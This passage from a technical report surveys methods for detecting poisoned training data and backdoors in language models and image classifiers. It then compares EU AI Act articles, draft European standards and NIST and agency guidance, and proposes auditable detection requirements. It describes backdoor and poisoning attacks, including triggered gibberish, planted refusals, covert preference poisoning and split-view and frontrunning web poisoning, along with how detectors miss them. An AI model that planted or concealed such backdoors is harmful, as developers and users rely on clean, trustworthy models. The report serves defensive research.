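Most of the detectors described so far search one class at a time, but text for a language model has no class labels. A pre-training corpus is a very large collection of unlabelled documents. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model on sample requests and answers, and almost every answer is different, so the answers don't sort the examples into classes either. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* that a classifier outputs a few scores, while a language model outputs a long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a large vocabulary. Most defences built for classifiers therefore can't be used on language models without changes.

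The lack of classes also means that poison makes up a smaller share of the data a detector examines together. Poison that is 1% of CIFAR-10 can be 9% of its target class, but in an unsorted corpus it is still only 1% of the data being searched, and the clean text varies far more than the clean images in a single class.

The other obstacle is cost, because retraining a large language model after the search would mean paying for pre-training twice. Wu and colleagues consider retraining impractical even for fine-tuning.

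### A few hundred documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

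The backdoor made a model output gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

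Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on attack success.

Any method that needs the poisoned documents to form a visible group fails at a rate this low. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest corpus would hold about 155 million documents. Even if the 250 poisoned documents lay 100 standard deviations from the clean ones in the representation, they would add only 1.6% to the variance in that direction, so the top singular vector would almost certainly follow a natural difference, such as that between code and fiction. The separation condition for spectral signatures would require a distance of about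 1,900 standard deviations.

In theory, SPECTRE handles rare poison better, but it needs a number of documents proportional to d²/ε². Even for representations of only 20 numbers, d²/ε² is about 150 trillion, ignoring the unknown constant.

A detector wouldn't have to find every poisoned document. Catching 60% of 250 would leave 100, which was too few to implant a backdoor in these experiments. But an attacker can compensate by planting more. If the detector catches 90%, planting 2,500 documents would still leave 250, and 2,500 documents are only 0.0016% of the largest corpus.

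The result covers simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pre-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Gibberish is conspicuous, so an ordinary quality filter might well remove these documents. Some triggers cannot be found by searching the text, because the attack in *Winter Soldier* (2025), which Souly and colleagues cite, teaches a model responses to prompts that never appear in the training corpus.

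### Scoring each example by its gradient

Some newer detectors avoid the problem of small groups by scoring each example on its own. They use the example's gradient, which describes how the model's weights should change to make the example's answer more likely. A defender can compute the gradient from the model before fine-tuning, so the search needs no extra training run.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, take the gradient of the model's final layer, a large table of numbers, and measure whether one pattern dominates it or many patterns contribute. They compute the 16 largest singular values of part of the table and divide each by their sum, which gives shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is

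H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

The score is 0 if a single pattern accounts for everything, 0.25 if two patterns contribute equally and 1 if all 16 do. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because the model has to learn two things from them, the normal task and the link between trigger and response. The detector sets its threshold in the valley between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

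Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with four datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 question-answer pairs, four kinds of trigger and 10% of the data poisoned. They compared it with two clustering methods. CUBE looks for groups in the model's representations. GraCeFul, by Wu and colleagues, sorts the gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

| Detector | Detection rate | F1 | Clean examples kept when there is no poison |
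|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2% to 100% | 31% to 71% | 73.4% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5% to 100% | 94% to 100% | 79.4% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 70% to 100% | 97.2% |

Filtering with GradSentry reduced attack success to 0% in all 16 settings, from between 49.8% and 99.5%. It also found all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate tested, from 1% to 90%. Both clustering methods had an F1 of 50% or less once most examples were poisoned. At that point, GraCeFul's smaller cluster should be the clean one. GradSentry's weakness was false alarms on one dataset, WebQA, where 42% to 47% of the examples it flagged were clean.

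These are good results against crude backdoors. Every poisoned answer in the tests ended with the same invitation to click on a link, so a defender could also find them by counting repeated phrases. The score may also partly measure length. Each token adds one pattern to the gradient, so if the training loss covers only the answer, a three-token answer can't score above 0.40. The attacker's sentence adds many more tokens, which raises that limit. A comparison with clean answers of the same length would show whether length affects the results.

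Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that padded the request and included part of the correct answer. GradSentry again found all the poisoned examples, but the attack kept the same final sentence.

Zhao and colleagues also did not test pre-training, and their experiments did not use poisoning rates as low as those that matter there. Their lowest rate, 1%, is about 6,000 times the share of poisoned text in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. On clean data, GradSentry wrongly removed between 0.06% and 10.6% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Even 0.06% of 155 million documents is about 93,000, which a developer could easily do without but which is too many for anyone to check by hand.

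Computing time is less of a barrier than it was. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed compressed gradients for 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors, using only the last four blocks of the network. At that speed, 155 million examples of similar length would take about a week.

Reddy and colleagues look for data that weakens a model's safety training, whether or not anyone planted it, by comparing each example's gradient with those of unsafe answers. In one test, they used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, and compared that code and matching secure code with the models' harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The insecure code was closer to those answers in 86.5% of random pairs of insecure and secure examples for a Mistral model, but in only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50%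 for guessing.

That method needs examples of the bad behaviour, and a defender who has them can sometimes do far better with another method. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from a bad output and rank the training examples by similarity to it. Their measure combines the model's representation of the request with the gradient at the start of the answer. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, 5% of them backdoored. For every model, at least 99.7% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned. Earlier attribution methods reached at most 7.7%, and a random ranking would give 5%.

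This is the best detection result on language-model data, but the task was easier because the defender must already have seen the backdoor activate. The method can therefore trace the cause of an incident, but it can't show that a dataset is free of backdoors before training.

### Poison that looks like ordinary answers

Anyone who knew about the malicious link could easily recognise the poison in the GradSentry tests, but other poison resembles normal training data. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) taught models to refuse harmless requests about chosen topics, using polite refusals like those in normal safety data. With 2% poison, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of the targeted requests.

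*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which training on short, ordinary-looking answers makes a model favour a particular person, country or religion. In the main version, the preference appears without a trigger, so the attack is not strictly a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues asked each trained model 50 variants of questions such as "Name your favorite religion". On average, the models named the target in 51% of answers over 32 runs on poisoned data and in 0.25% over 32 runs on clean data.

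The first two detectors were simple filters. One looks for unusually frequent words, and the other uses another language model to judge each example. Both caught every example of a crude backdoor that relied on an inserted nonsense word. Neither caught more than 6% of the subtle poison, even when the judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The basic versions of the two filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset, so most of these detections could have been false alarms.

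A stronger model in the same role, given a description of two other covert attacks, caught all 2,070 poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones, so the judge's result was not simply due to a lack of ability.

Draganov and colleagues then applied four detectors that work on representations. The only unfamiliar one, isolation forest, flags points that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target once trained on the examples that remained after each defence. For the control in the first row, they removed 10% of the examples at random.

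| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewording every answer | 24% | 32% | 22% | 52% |

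The four detectors left attack success between 30% and 82%, compared with 36% to 78% for random removal. Activation clustering did slightly better than random removal on all four targets, but each run had 50 questions, so chance could easily move a single figure by 10 points.

The test left out two things these detectors depend on, so it does not show that they fail on language-model data in general. The first is a network trained on the suspect data. Draganov and colleagues took their representations from a general-purpose sentence encoder that had not been trained on the poison, so training could not have amplified the poison's signal.

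The second is a majority of clean examples. The datasets in the main experiments consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so there were no clean ones to compare them with. A detector that discards a suspicious minority leaves a smaller set that is still entirely poisoned. The spectral signatures method also begins by subtracting the average representation, which removes any shift that all the examples share.

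Draganov and colleagues built a version with a trigger, in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. Neither judging the examples nor rewording them stopped the attack. Running the four detectors on that mixture, with the trained model's own representations, would be a much fairer test.

The classifier in the table is better evidence that single examples reveal little about whether they are poisoned. Draganov and colleagues trained it on labelled samples of clean data and of the poison for all four targets, which no real defender would have. It still identified the right category only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Rewording was the most effective defence on average, and it cut attack success on GPT-4.1 Mini by more than half for three of the four targets. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their strongest defences marginal. That understates these three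 results, although the attack survived in every case.

The attack also needs a large share of the data. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, so success depended on the percentage, unlike in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The difference is probably because clean examples counteract a general preference but do little to counteract a backdoor, whose trigger they rarely contain. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar limit for Gemma 3 12B. With smaller poisoned shares, the model named Reagan no more often than before training. The attack therefore mainly endangers developers who get most of a fine-tuning set from one untrustworthy source.

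### A signal in the average

Averaging thousands of answers can make a shift obvious even when it is too small to see in a single answer. If the poison moved each answer's representation by 0.05 standard deviations in one direction, the average of 10,000 answers would be five standard errors from the value expected without poisoning.

Jürß and Liò (2026) use this effect in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*. They have a clean model answer the same requests, convert both sets of answers into sentence embeddings, and subtract the average clean embedding from the average suspect one. They then find the words closest to the difference. For a dataset biased towards Catholicism, one version of the method returned words such as "spirituality" and "dignity".

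When the defender had a clean version of the model that wrote the poison to use as the reference, a word related to the true target was among the 20 closest for 97% of the datasets. Words related to one of the other targets appeared in 7% of the comparisons. With other models as the reference, which is more realistic, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method sometimes confused similar targets, such as Reagan and Stalin, and it doesn't distinguish praise from criticism.

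This is strong evidence that the sentence embeddings were not the only reason the four detectors failed. Such embeddings carry the signal, but it is a property of the whole dataset, so it is lost when a detector ranks examples against their own average. Comparing the dataset with an outside reference preserves it.

The defender learns what the dataset promotes but not which examples to delete. Jürß and Liò also used datasets that were entirely poisoned. If only 1% of the answers in the example above were poisoned, the shift in the average would be one hundredth as large and too small to distinguish from noise.

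### Auditing the trained model

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from (provenance) with audits of whole datasets and of the trained model, including white-box methods that examine the model's internals. Their own audits used only the model's answers and had mixed results.

Petri, an automated tool in which one language model interrogates another, barely distinguished poisoned models from a clean one. Asking direct questions, such as who the model is loyal to, worked better. The table shows how often a judge model then flagged a problem.

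| Model | Attack without a trigger | Attack with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% |

When the poisoned behavior needed no trigger, the judge flagged every poisoned model as suspicious, but it also flagged the clean one in 30% of the audits. It seldom identified the problem, naming Reagan, the actual target, in at most 40% of the audits of any model. When the behavior needed a trigger, three of the four poisoned models raised about as little suspicion as the clean one, and direct questioning never led the judge to identify a backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to use it by accident.

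White-box audits may do better because they can detect contamination before the model misbehaves. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for changes in a model's internal representations on unlabelled prompts, after filtering out changes that reflect only style. At 1% contamination of the fine-tuning data, it separated contaminated from clean models perfectly across four model designs, and it raised no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. The models' answers showed no harmful behaviour until contamination exceeded 7.5%. Like the average of a dataset, such an audit can show that something is wrong, but developers need a separate search of the data to find the examples responsible.

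## What safety and security standards ask about poisoned data

The researchers who built and tested these detectors chose their own attacks and measures of success, but a developer who has to satisfy a regulator needs agreed rules on what to look for and how much of it to find. The European Union's AI Act will soon legally require measures against data poisoning for some systems, and European standards bodies are drafting the technical details. International standards and government guidance also cover training data, though few recommend or require searching it for poison.

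### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need outside approval under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5, quoted in part by the law firm Lewis Silkin, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. A later sentence, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires technical solutions to include, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" that try to manipulate the training set. It also covers tampering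 with pre-trained components, which the Act calls model poisoning.

The developer of a medical scan classifier could try to prevent poisoning by restricting who can add images, and detect it by running one of the detectors described above. If a detector raises an alarm, the developer could respond by halting training, and resolve the problem by deleting the poisoned scans and retraining. As a control, a doctor could check every result so that a surviving backdoor does less harm.

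The article doesn't specify when detection has to happen, which method to use or how much poison a detector must find. A provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market) could screen inputs while the system is in use and argue that this counts as detection.

The phrase "where appropriate" is also open to interpretation. A hospital that took every scan itself and stored the files securely has a good case that a search would add little. A company that collected its images from the web has a much weaker case, but the article gives regulators no figure or method they could use to challenge it.

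Article 15(5) is about attacks, so its reference to data poisoning doesn't cover natural backdoors, which arise without an attacker. Its separate mention of "model flaws" might apply to them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research on robustness covers both adversarial and non-adversarial problems in training data.

The Act could lead to more exact measures, because paragraph 2 of Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). These could include a benchmark for detecting poisoned data, but the paragraph doesn't require one.

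### Article 10 and the technical documentation

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for training, validation and testing data. Davenport (2025) quotes most of the article in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a set of slides about the European standard meant to support it. Providers must manage the collection, origin, labelling and cleaning of their data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

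Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, and it requires measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" only for biases. Dirty-label examples are clearly errors, so a provider that takes the article seriously has a reason to look for them. Clean-label examples are harder to count as errors, because their labels are correct and the trigger may be just an object in the background.

The provider must also write technical documentation showing how the system complies. Annex IV of the Act lists what this must contain, including where the data came from and how the provider cleaned it, and gives outlier detection as an example of a cleaning method. This is the Act's closest reference to the kind of search described in this report, since spectral signatures and SPECTRE are both forms of outlier detection. But the provider only has to describe the cleaning methods it used and does not have to use any particular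 one. Checking patient records for implausible ages would also count as outlier detection.

Many providers build on a model that someone else trained, so they can't search its training set. Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A provider could use this agreement to ask for the results of a search, though the article doesn't list training data among the things a supplier must share. The requirement doesn't apply to free and open-source tools and components, except general-purpose AI models.

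### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

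The amendment left Article 15 unchanged. It moved the permission to process sensitive personal data for bias correction from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and adjusted Article 10's cross-references, but did not change the rules on data quality and governance.

The European Union also added a provision to Article 42 for high-risk systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. Such a system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. A provider using this route therefore follows a different procedure but probably still has to consider poisoned data.

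Two of this report's main examples, traffic-sign classifiers in cars and general-purpose language models, are largely outside these rules. The AI Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, so Article 15(5) does not directly apply to the classifiers, though future rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account. The article also does not directly apply to companies that train general-purpose language models, because it covers high-risk systems and the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

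### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

Once the EU has cited a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers and doesn't have to prove this separately. For Article 15(5), the wording of the standard could therefore matter more in practice than the wording of the Act.

The relevant draft is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations. The European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, they missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a later one in August 2025.

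On 7 May 2026, the draft standard, prEN 18282, went to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, was open for comment until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. By late October 2026, the only harmonised standard published for the AI Act covered quality management, and prEN 18282 was still in development. It currently gives no presumption of conformity.

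To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided they could skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave any comments for the next version. If they do this with the draft prEN 18282, a reviewer who found its clause on detecting poisoned data too vague would have to wait for the second edition to see it changed.

CEN and CENELEC make the table of contents, introduction, scope and some of the definitions public. The requirements appear only in the full text, which DIN sells from €149.80.

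According to the contents list, a provider determines the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, selects measures, tests them and documents the result, in that order. Clause 10.1, on data poisoning, has five parts named after the five verbs in Article 15(5). Clause 11.4 covers "poisoning resistance testing" and clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria.

The scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately meets its goal. This is the most promising phrase in the European documents, because an objective criterion for a detector would presumably involve something like a detection rate. However, the public parts don't specify a detection method or a threshold.

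Judging by the page numbers, the paid text probably doesn't go into much detail either. The part on detecting data poisoning and the part after it both begin on page 25, so the first takes up less than a page. The clauses on poisoning resistance testing and acceptance criteria are also shorter than a page each. That is enough room for a threshold but probably not for a full test procedure, which would have to specify the attacks, the poisoning rates and the networks, all of which strongly affected the results in earlier sections.

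The contents list also has a heading for "attacker knowledge assumptions" under adversarial testing, which in this draft seems to mean mainly testing with inputs designed to fool a finished model. Poisoning resistance testing has no such heading, although assumptions about what the attacker knows matter just as much there, as SPECTRE's failure against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 showed.

The list of definitions is roughly alphabetical and goes from "availability" to "circumstances" with no entry for "backdoor". The definitions themselves are broad. A data poisoning attack can manipulate either training data or data that a system retrieves while in use. "Detect" means a measure "intended to identify the occurrence or attempted occurrence" of threats or attacks, so a detector that finds none of the poison still counts. A note adds that detection can rely on data characteristics or system behaviour,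 and can take place during training, deployment or operation, so searching a training set and monitoring a finished system would both qualify.

The introduction also lets a provider use an alternative when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. It acknowledges that no set of measures can guarantee security against every attack. Both points are reasonable given the state of the research. A rule that every provider must run SPECTRE would be useless against some attacks and impractical for a large language model. But giving providers more freedom to choose their own measures makes it more important how the standard tests those measures.

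### The draft dataset standard, prEN 18284

A separate draft, prEN 18284, supports Article 10. It covers the quality and governance of datasets, according to DIN's German project page, *Artificial Intelligence*. The draft defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, but its published scope doesn't mention poisoning. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards body, listed the draft as under development in July 2026, and the European Parliament's timeline shows that it still was in October.

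An earlier version did cover poisoning. According to Davenport, who leads the working group, the draft in June 2025 had one clause on poisoned data and another on poisoned annotations. This division is useful because it roughly matches the one between clean-label and dirty-label attacks. Both clauses referred the reader to the cybersecurity standard.

Leaving the technical details to one standard makes sense if that standard contains them. According to its introduction, prEN 18282 doesn't replace requirements on data governance. If its page on detection turns out to be general, a provider could follow both standards and still not know whether it has to search its training set. Davenport also notes that the working group can't simply borrow from standards written for the Cyber Resilience Act, which doesn't cover some systems that the AI Act does.

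### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, the third official European standards organisation, has already published a standard on AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It is numbered EN 304 223 and is free to download. It is a full European standard, but it isn't harmonised under the AI Act. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. Following the standard is voluntary unless a customer or another rule requires it.

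According to a January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, the standard sets minimum security measures for the whole life of an AI system and counts data poisoning among the high-risk threats. It builds on the UK government's Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security, which the UK plans to update to match the standard.

The UK code, published in January 2025, makes several demands that concern training data:

- Developers must analyse threats to their systems, and this analysis should include data poisoning.
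- They must apply appropriate checks and sanitisation to data, and repeat them when they revise the model in response to feedback.
- If they use public data, they must record where it came from and how they obtained it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time.
- The operators of a finished system should analyse its logs for unexpected behaviour, which could be a sign of poisoning.

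According to the code, the record-keeping rule exists because developers will probably discover poison only after training, if at all. This is realistic given current detectors, especially for language models. Records let a developer check whether its training set includes a source later reported as poisoned, though they can't reveal an unknown attack. Records would also make it easier to use the method of Li, Zhao and colleagues, which traces a bad output back to the training examples behind it.

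The code's call for "checks and sanitisation" comes close to requiring a search for poisoned data. But it doesn't name a method or a success rate, so a developer could comply by running SCR or TraceGuard, or by removing duplicates and corrupted files. An auditor can check compliance with the record-keeping rule much more easily, by picking a few training examples and asking for their sources.

An older ETSI report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), lists "dataset and model analysis" among the technologies that can preserve the integrity of data, alongside cryptography and federated learning. ETSI had therefore already considered examining the data itself, but the report only surveys options and sets no requirements.

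### Data quality and vehicle safety

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1, an overview with terminology, as *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025). Part 3, which CEN has as the draft *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025), sets requirements for managing and continually improving data quality. Part 4, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), describes organisational approaches to data quality. ISO sells the full texts, but the scopes of Parts 3 and 4 are public and don't mention attackers.

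These quality checks are designed to catch honest mistakes. If a contractor mislabels 2% of road signs at random, checking a sample of 500 labels should turn up about ten errors. If an attacker poisons 0.3% of the set, the rate in the main retest by Qi and colleagues, the same sample would contain one or two poisoned images. If the attack is clean-label, the inspector would probably accept them. A dataset can therefore score well on correctness, completeness and representativeness and still contain a working backdoor.

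The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It has a chapter on data and calls for an assurance argument from the manufacturer, which is a structured case that the system is safe enough. ISO sells the full text, but the scope is public. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but not deliberate attacks. Car makers deal with attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, a separate cybersecurity standard that isn't specific to AI.

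This division could let both teams miss a backdoor like the one in the stop-sign experiment. The poisoned images are a flaw in the data, which is the safety team's responsibility, but an attacker put them there, and attacks are the security team's responsibility. The safety team's usual tests on clean images would not reveal the backdoor, and a security team that mainly protects networks and software may never look at the images. ISO and IEC are also developing a series on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which Portail Qualité listed as unfinished in July 2026.

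### Guidance from NIST and security agencies

The clearest official advice to search training data comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) recommends analysing data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training or fine-tuning, and suggests methods such as anomaly detection and data filtering. It also recommends verifying the data's integrity and, where known, its origin. These recommendations are voluntary, and NIST provides no test or target for how much poison a developer should find.

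NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers the methods in more detail and describes activation clustering by name. It also warns that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. The results in earlier sections support this, except when half or more of a class is poisoned.

In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. Bird & Bird's *AI Data Security in the Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, describes two ways an attacker can poison data collected from the web. Split-view poisoning works because many large datasets are only lists of links. After a curator has approved an image, the attacker buys the expired domain that hosted it and puts a different image at the same address. In frontrunning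 poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, so the copy captures the change before volunteers can undo it.

The recommended protections include verifying datasets, attaching digital credentials to content and asking data providers for formal certification. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, stops split-view poisoning if the curator computed it when approving the image. A replacement image would produce a different code, so the developer could reject it. A hash doesn't help against frontrunning or a supplier who poisoned the data from the start, because in both cases the data is already poisoned when the code is computed.

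Certification has a similar limit. A supplier can honestly certify that its data contain no known malicious content, but it has no better detectors than the developer. Its signature is good evidence of who supplied the data and that nobody has changed them since, but much weaker evidence that the data were clean when the supplier signed them.

The joint guidance also recommends running anomaly detection before training to find and remove suspicious data points. Like NIST's advice, it recommends a search but lets the developer choose the method and decide what counts as success.

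### The documents compared

The binding law doesn't explicitly require searching the training set, and the documents that recommend it are voluntary. The full texts of prEN 18282, prEN 18284, the ISO/IEC 5259 series and ISO/PAS 8800 are paywalled or unpublished, so the table covers only their public scopes, contents lists and descriptions.

| Document | Legal force | What it asks about poisoning | Evidence it names | Requires a search of the training set? |
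|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, where appropriate | Technical documentation | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Same | Nothing by name, but data should be as free of errors as possible | Technical documentation, including data origin and cleaning methods | No |
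| prEN 18282 | None yet (draft) | The same five kinds of measure, plus poisoning resistance testing | Documentation of measures and testing, with acceptance criteria in the paid text | Not in the public parts |
| prEN 18284 | None yet (draft) | Clauses on poisoned data and annotations in the June 2025 version, both referring to the cybersecurity standard | Metrics of dataset quality | Not in the public parts |
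| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code it builds on | Voluntary | Threat analysis, checks and sanitisation of data (UK code) | Records of where public data came from (UK code) | No specific search (UK code) |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Voluntary | Nothing in the public scopes of parts 3 and 4 | Data-quality management processes | Not in those scopes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Nothing in the public scope | An assurance argument | Not in the public scope |
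| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary | Analysis of data for signs of poisoning before training | Checks of origin and integrity | Recommends one |
| Joint agency guidance on AI data security | Voluntary | Dataset verification and anomaly detection | Content credentials and certification by suppliers | Recommends one |

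## A detection requirement that an auditor could check

The official advice to search training data doesn't define a successful search. An auditor can check a requirement only if it specifies what evidence the developer must produce and what result counts as a failure. Two auditors with the same evidence should then reach the same verdict.

### Three possible wordings

The following wordings are proposals for comparison, not quotations from any standard:

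- **Named detector:** The provider shall run SPECTRE on the training set and delete the examples it flags.
- **Set detection rate:** The provider shall use a detector that finds at least 95% of the poisoned examples in each listed attack and flags at most 2% of clean examples.
- **Declared threat model:** The provider shall state who could alter its data, how many examples they could alter and what they know about the detector, and shall justify its method against that attacker.

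If a requirement names a detector, an auditor with the data can easily check compliance by rerunning the detector and comparing the flagged examples. But passing this check proves only that the provider ran the detector. SPECTRE has already missed almost all the poison from two adaptive attacks, and an attacker who reads the requirement knows which detector to evade. The requirement would also become outdated. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that standards usually take years to update while AI capabilities change within months.

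Requiring a set detection rate lets providers choose their own detectors and gives auditors results they can compare. Its weakness is the fixed list of attacks, because attackers can use other attacks and providers can tune their detectors to the listed ones. In the extreme case, a text search for "travelerthehorse" would pass a test made from the film-review attack and be useless against any other. The list also can't include adaptive attacks on detectors developed later. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky (2025) argues more broadly that AI rules wrongly presume benchmarks can validate safety the way crash tests do for cars.

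Keeping the test attacks secret and replacing them regularly would help. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that the audited company can't observe, and a commitment from the company not to train on the test material.

Requiring providers to declare a threat model suits a wider range of systems, because each provider can choose a method that fits its data and likely attackers. But a provider can declare an attacker that its method easily detects. For example, activation clustering will look excellent if the provider assumes that the attacker puts a visible sticker on 10% of the training images in a class. An auditor can easily confirm that the provider wrote a justification, but judging its quality takes expertise, and two auditors may disagree. Brundage and colleagues note that overly flexible standards encourage companies to shop for favourable opinions.

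A better requirement, also a proposal, would combine a declared threat model with a measured detection rate. The standard would require the provider to assume an attacker at least as strong as one who knows the detector and controls as much data as the largest untrusted supplier contributed. The auditor would then poison a copy of the provider's data as that attacker would and measure how much of the poison the detector finds. An auditor can check each supplier's share against purchase records, but cannot check a bare claim that "at most 0.1% is poisoned".

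### The October 2026 label audit

An accurate detection score can still favour the wrong detector. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this with FLIP, an attack that changes only the labels in a training set. FLIP chooses the labels so that a network trained on them develops much as it would if trained on images with a trigger. Changing 1,500 labels, or 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, made a small network classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer.

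Dey and Islam kept the labels and detectors the same and changed only the network that supplied the representations. One detector counted how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. In an attack that made the network classify dog images containing the trigger as cats, the detector's AUROC was 0.546 with the network trained on the poisoned labels, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image network that had not been trained on those labels, and to 0.995 with a network of the original design trained on correct labels. Training on the false labels had therefore made the representation much less useful for this check.

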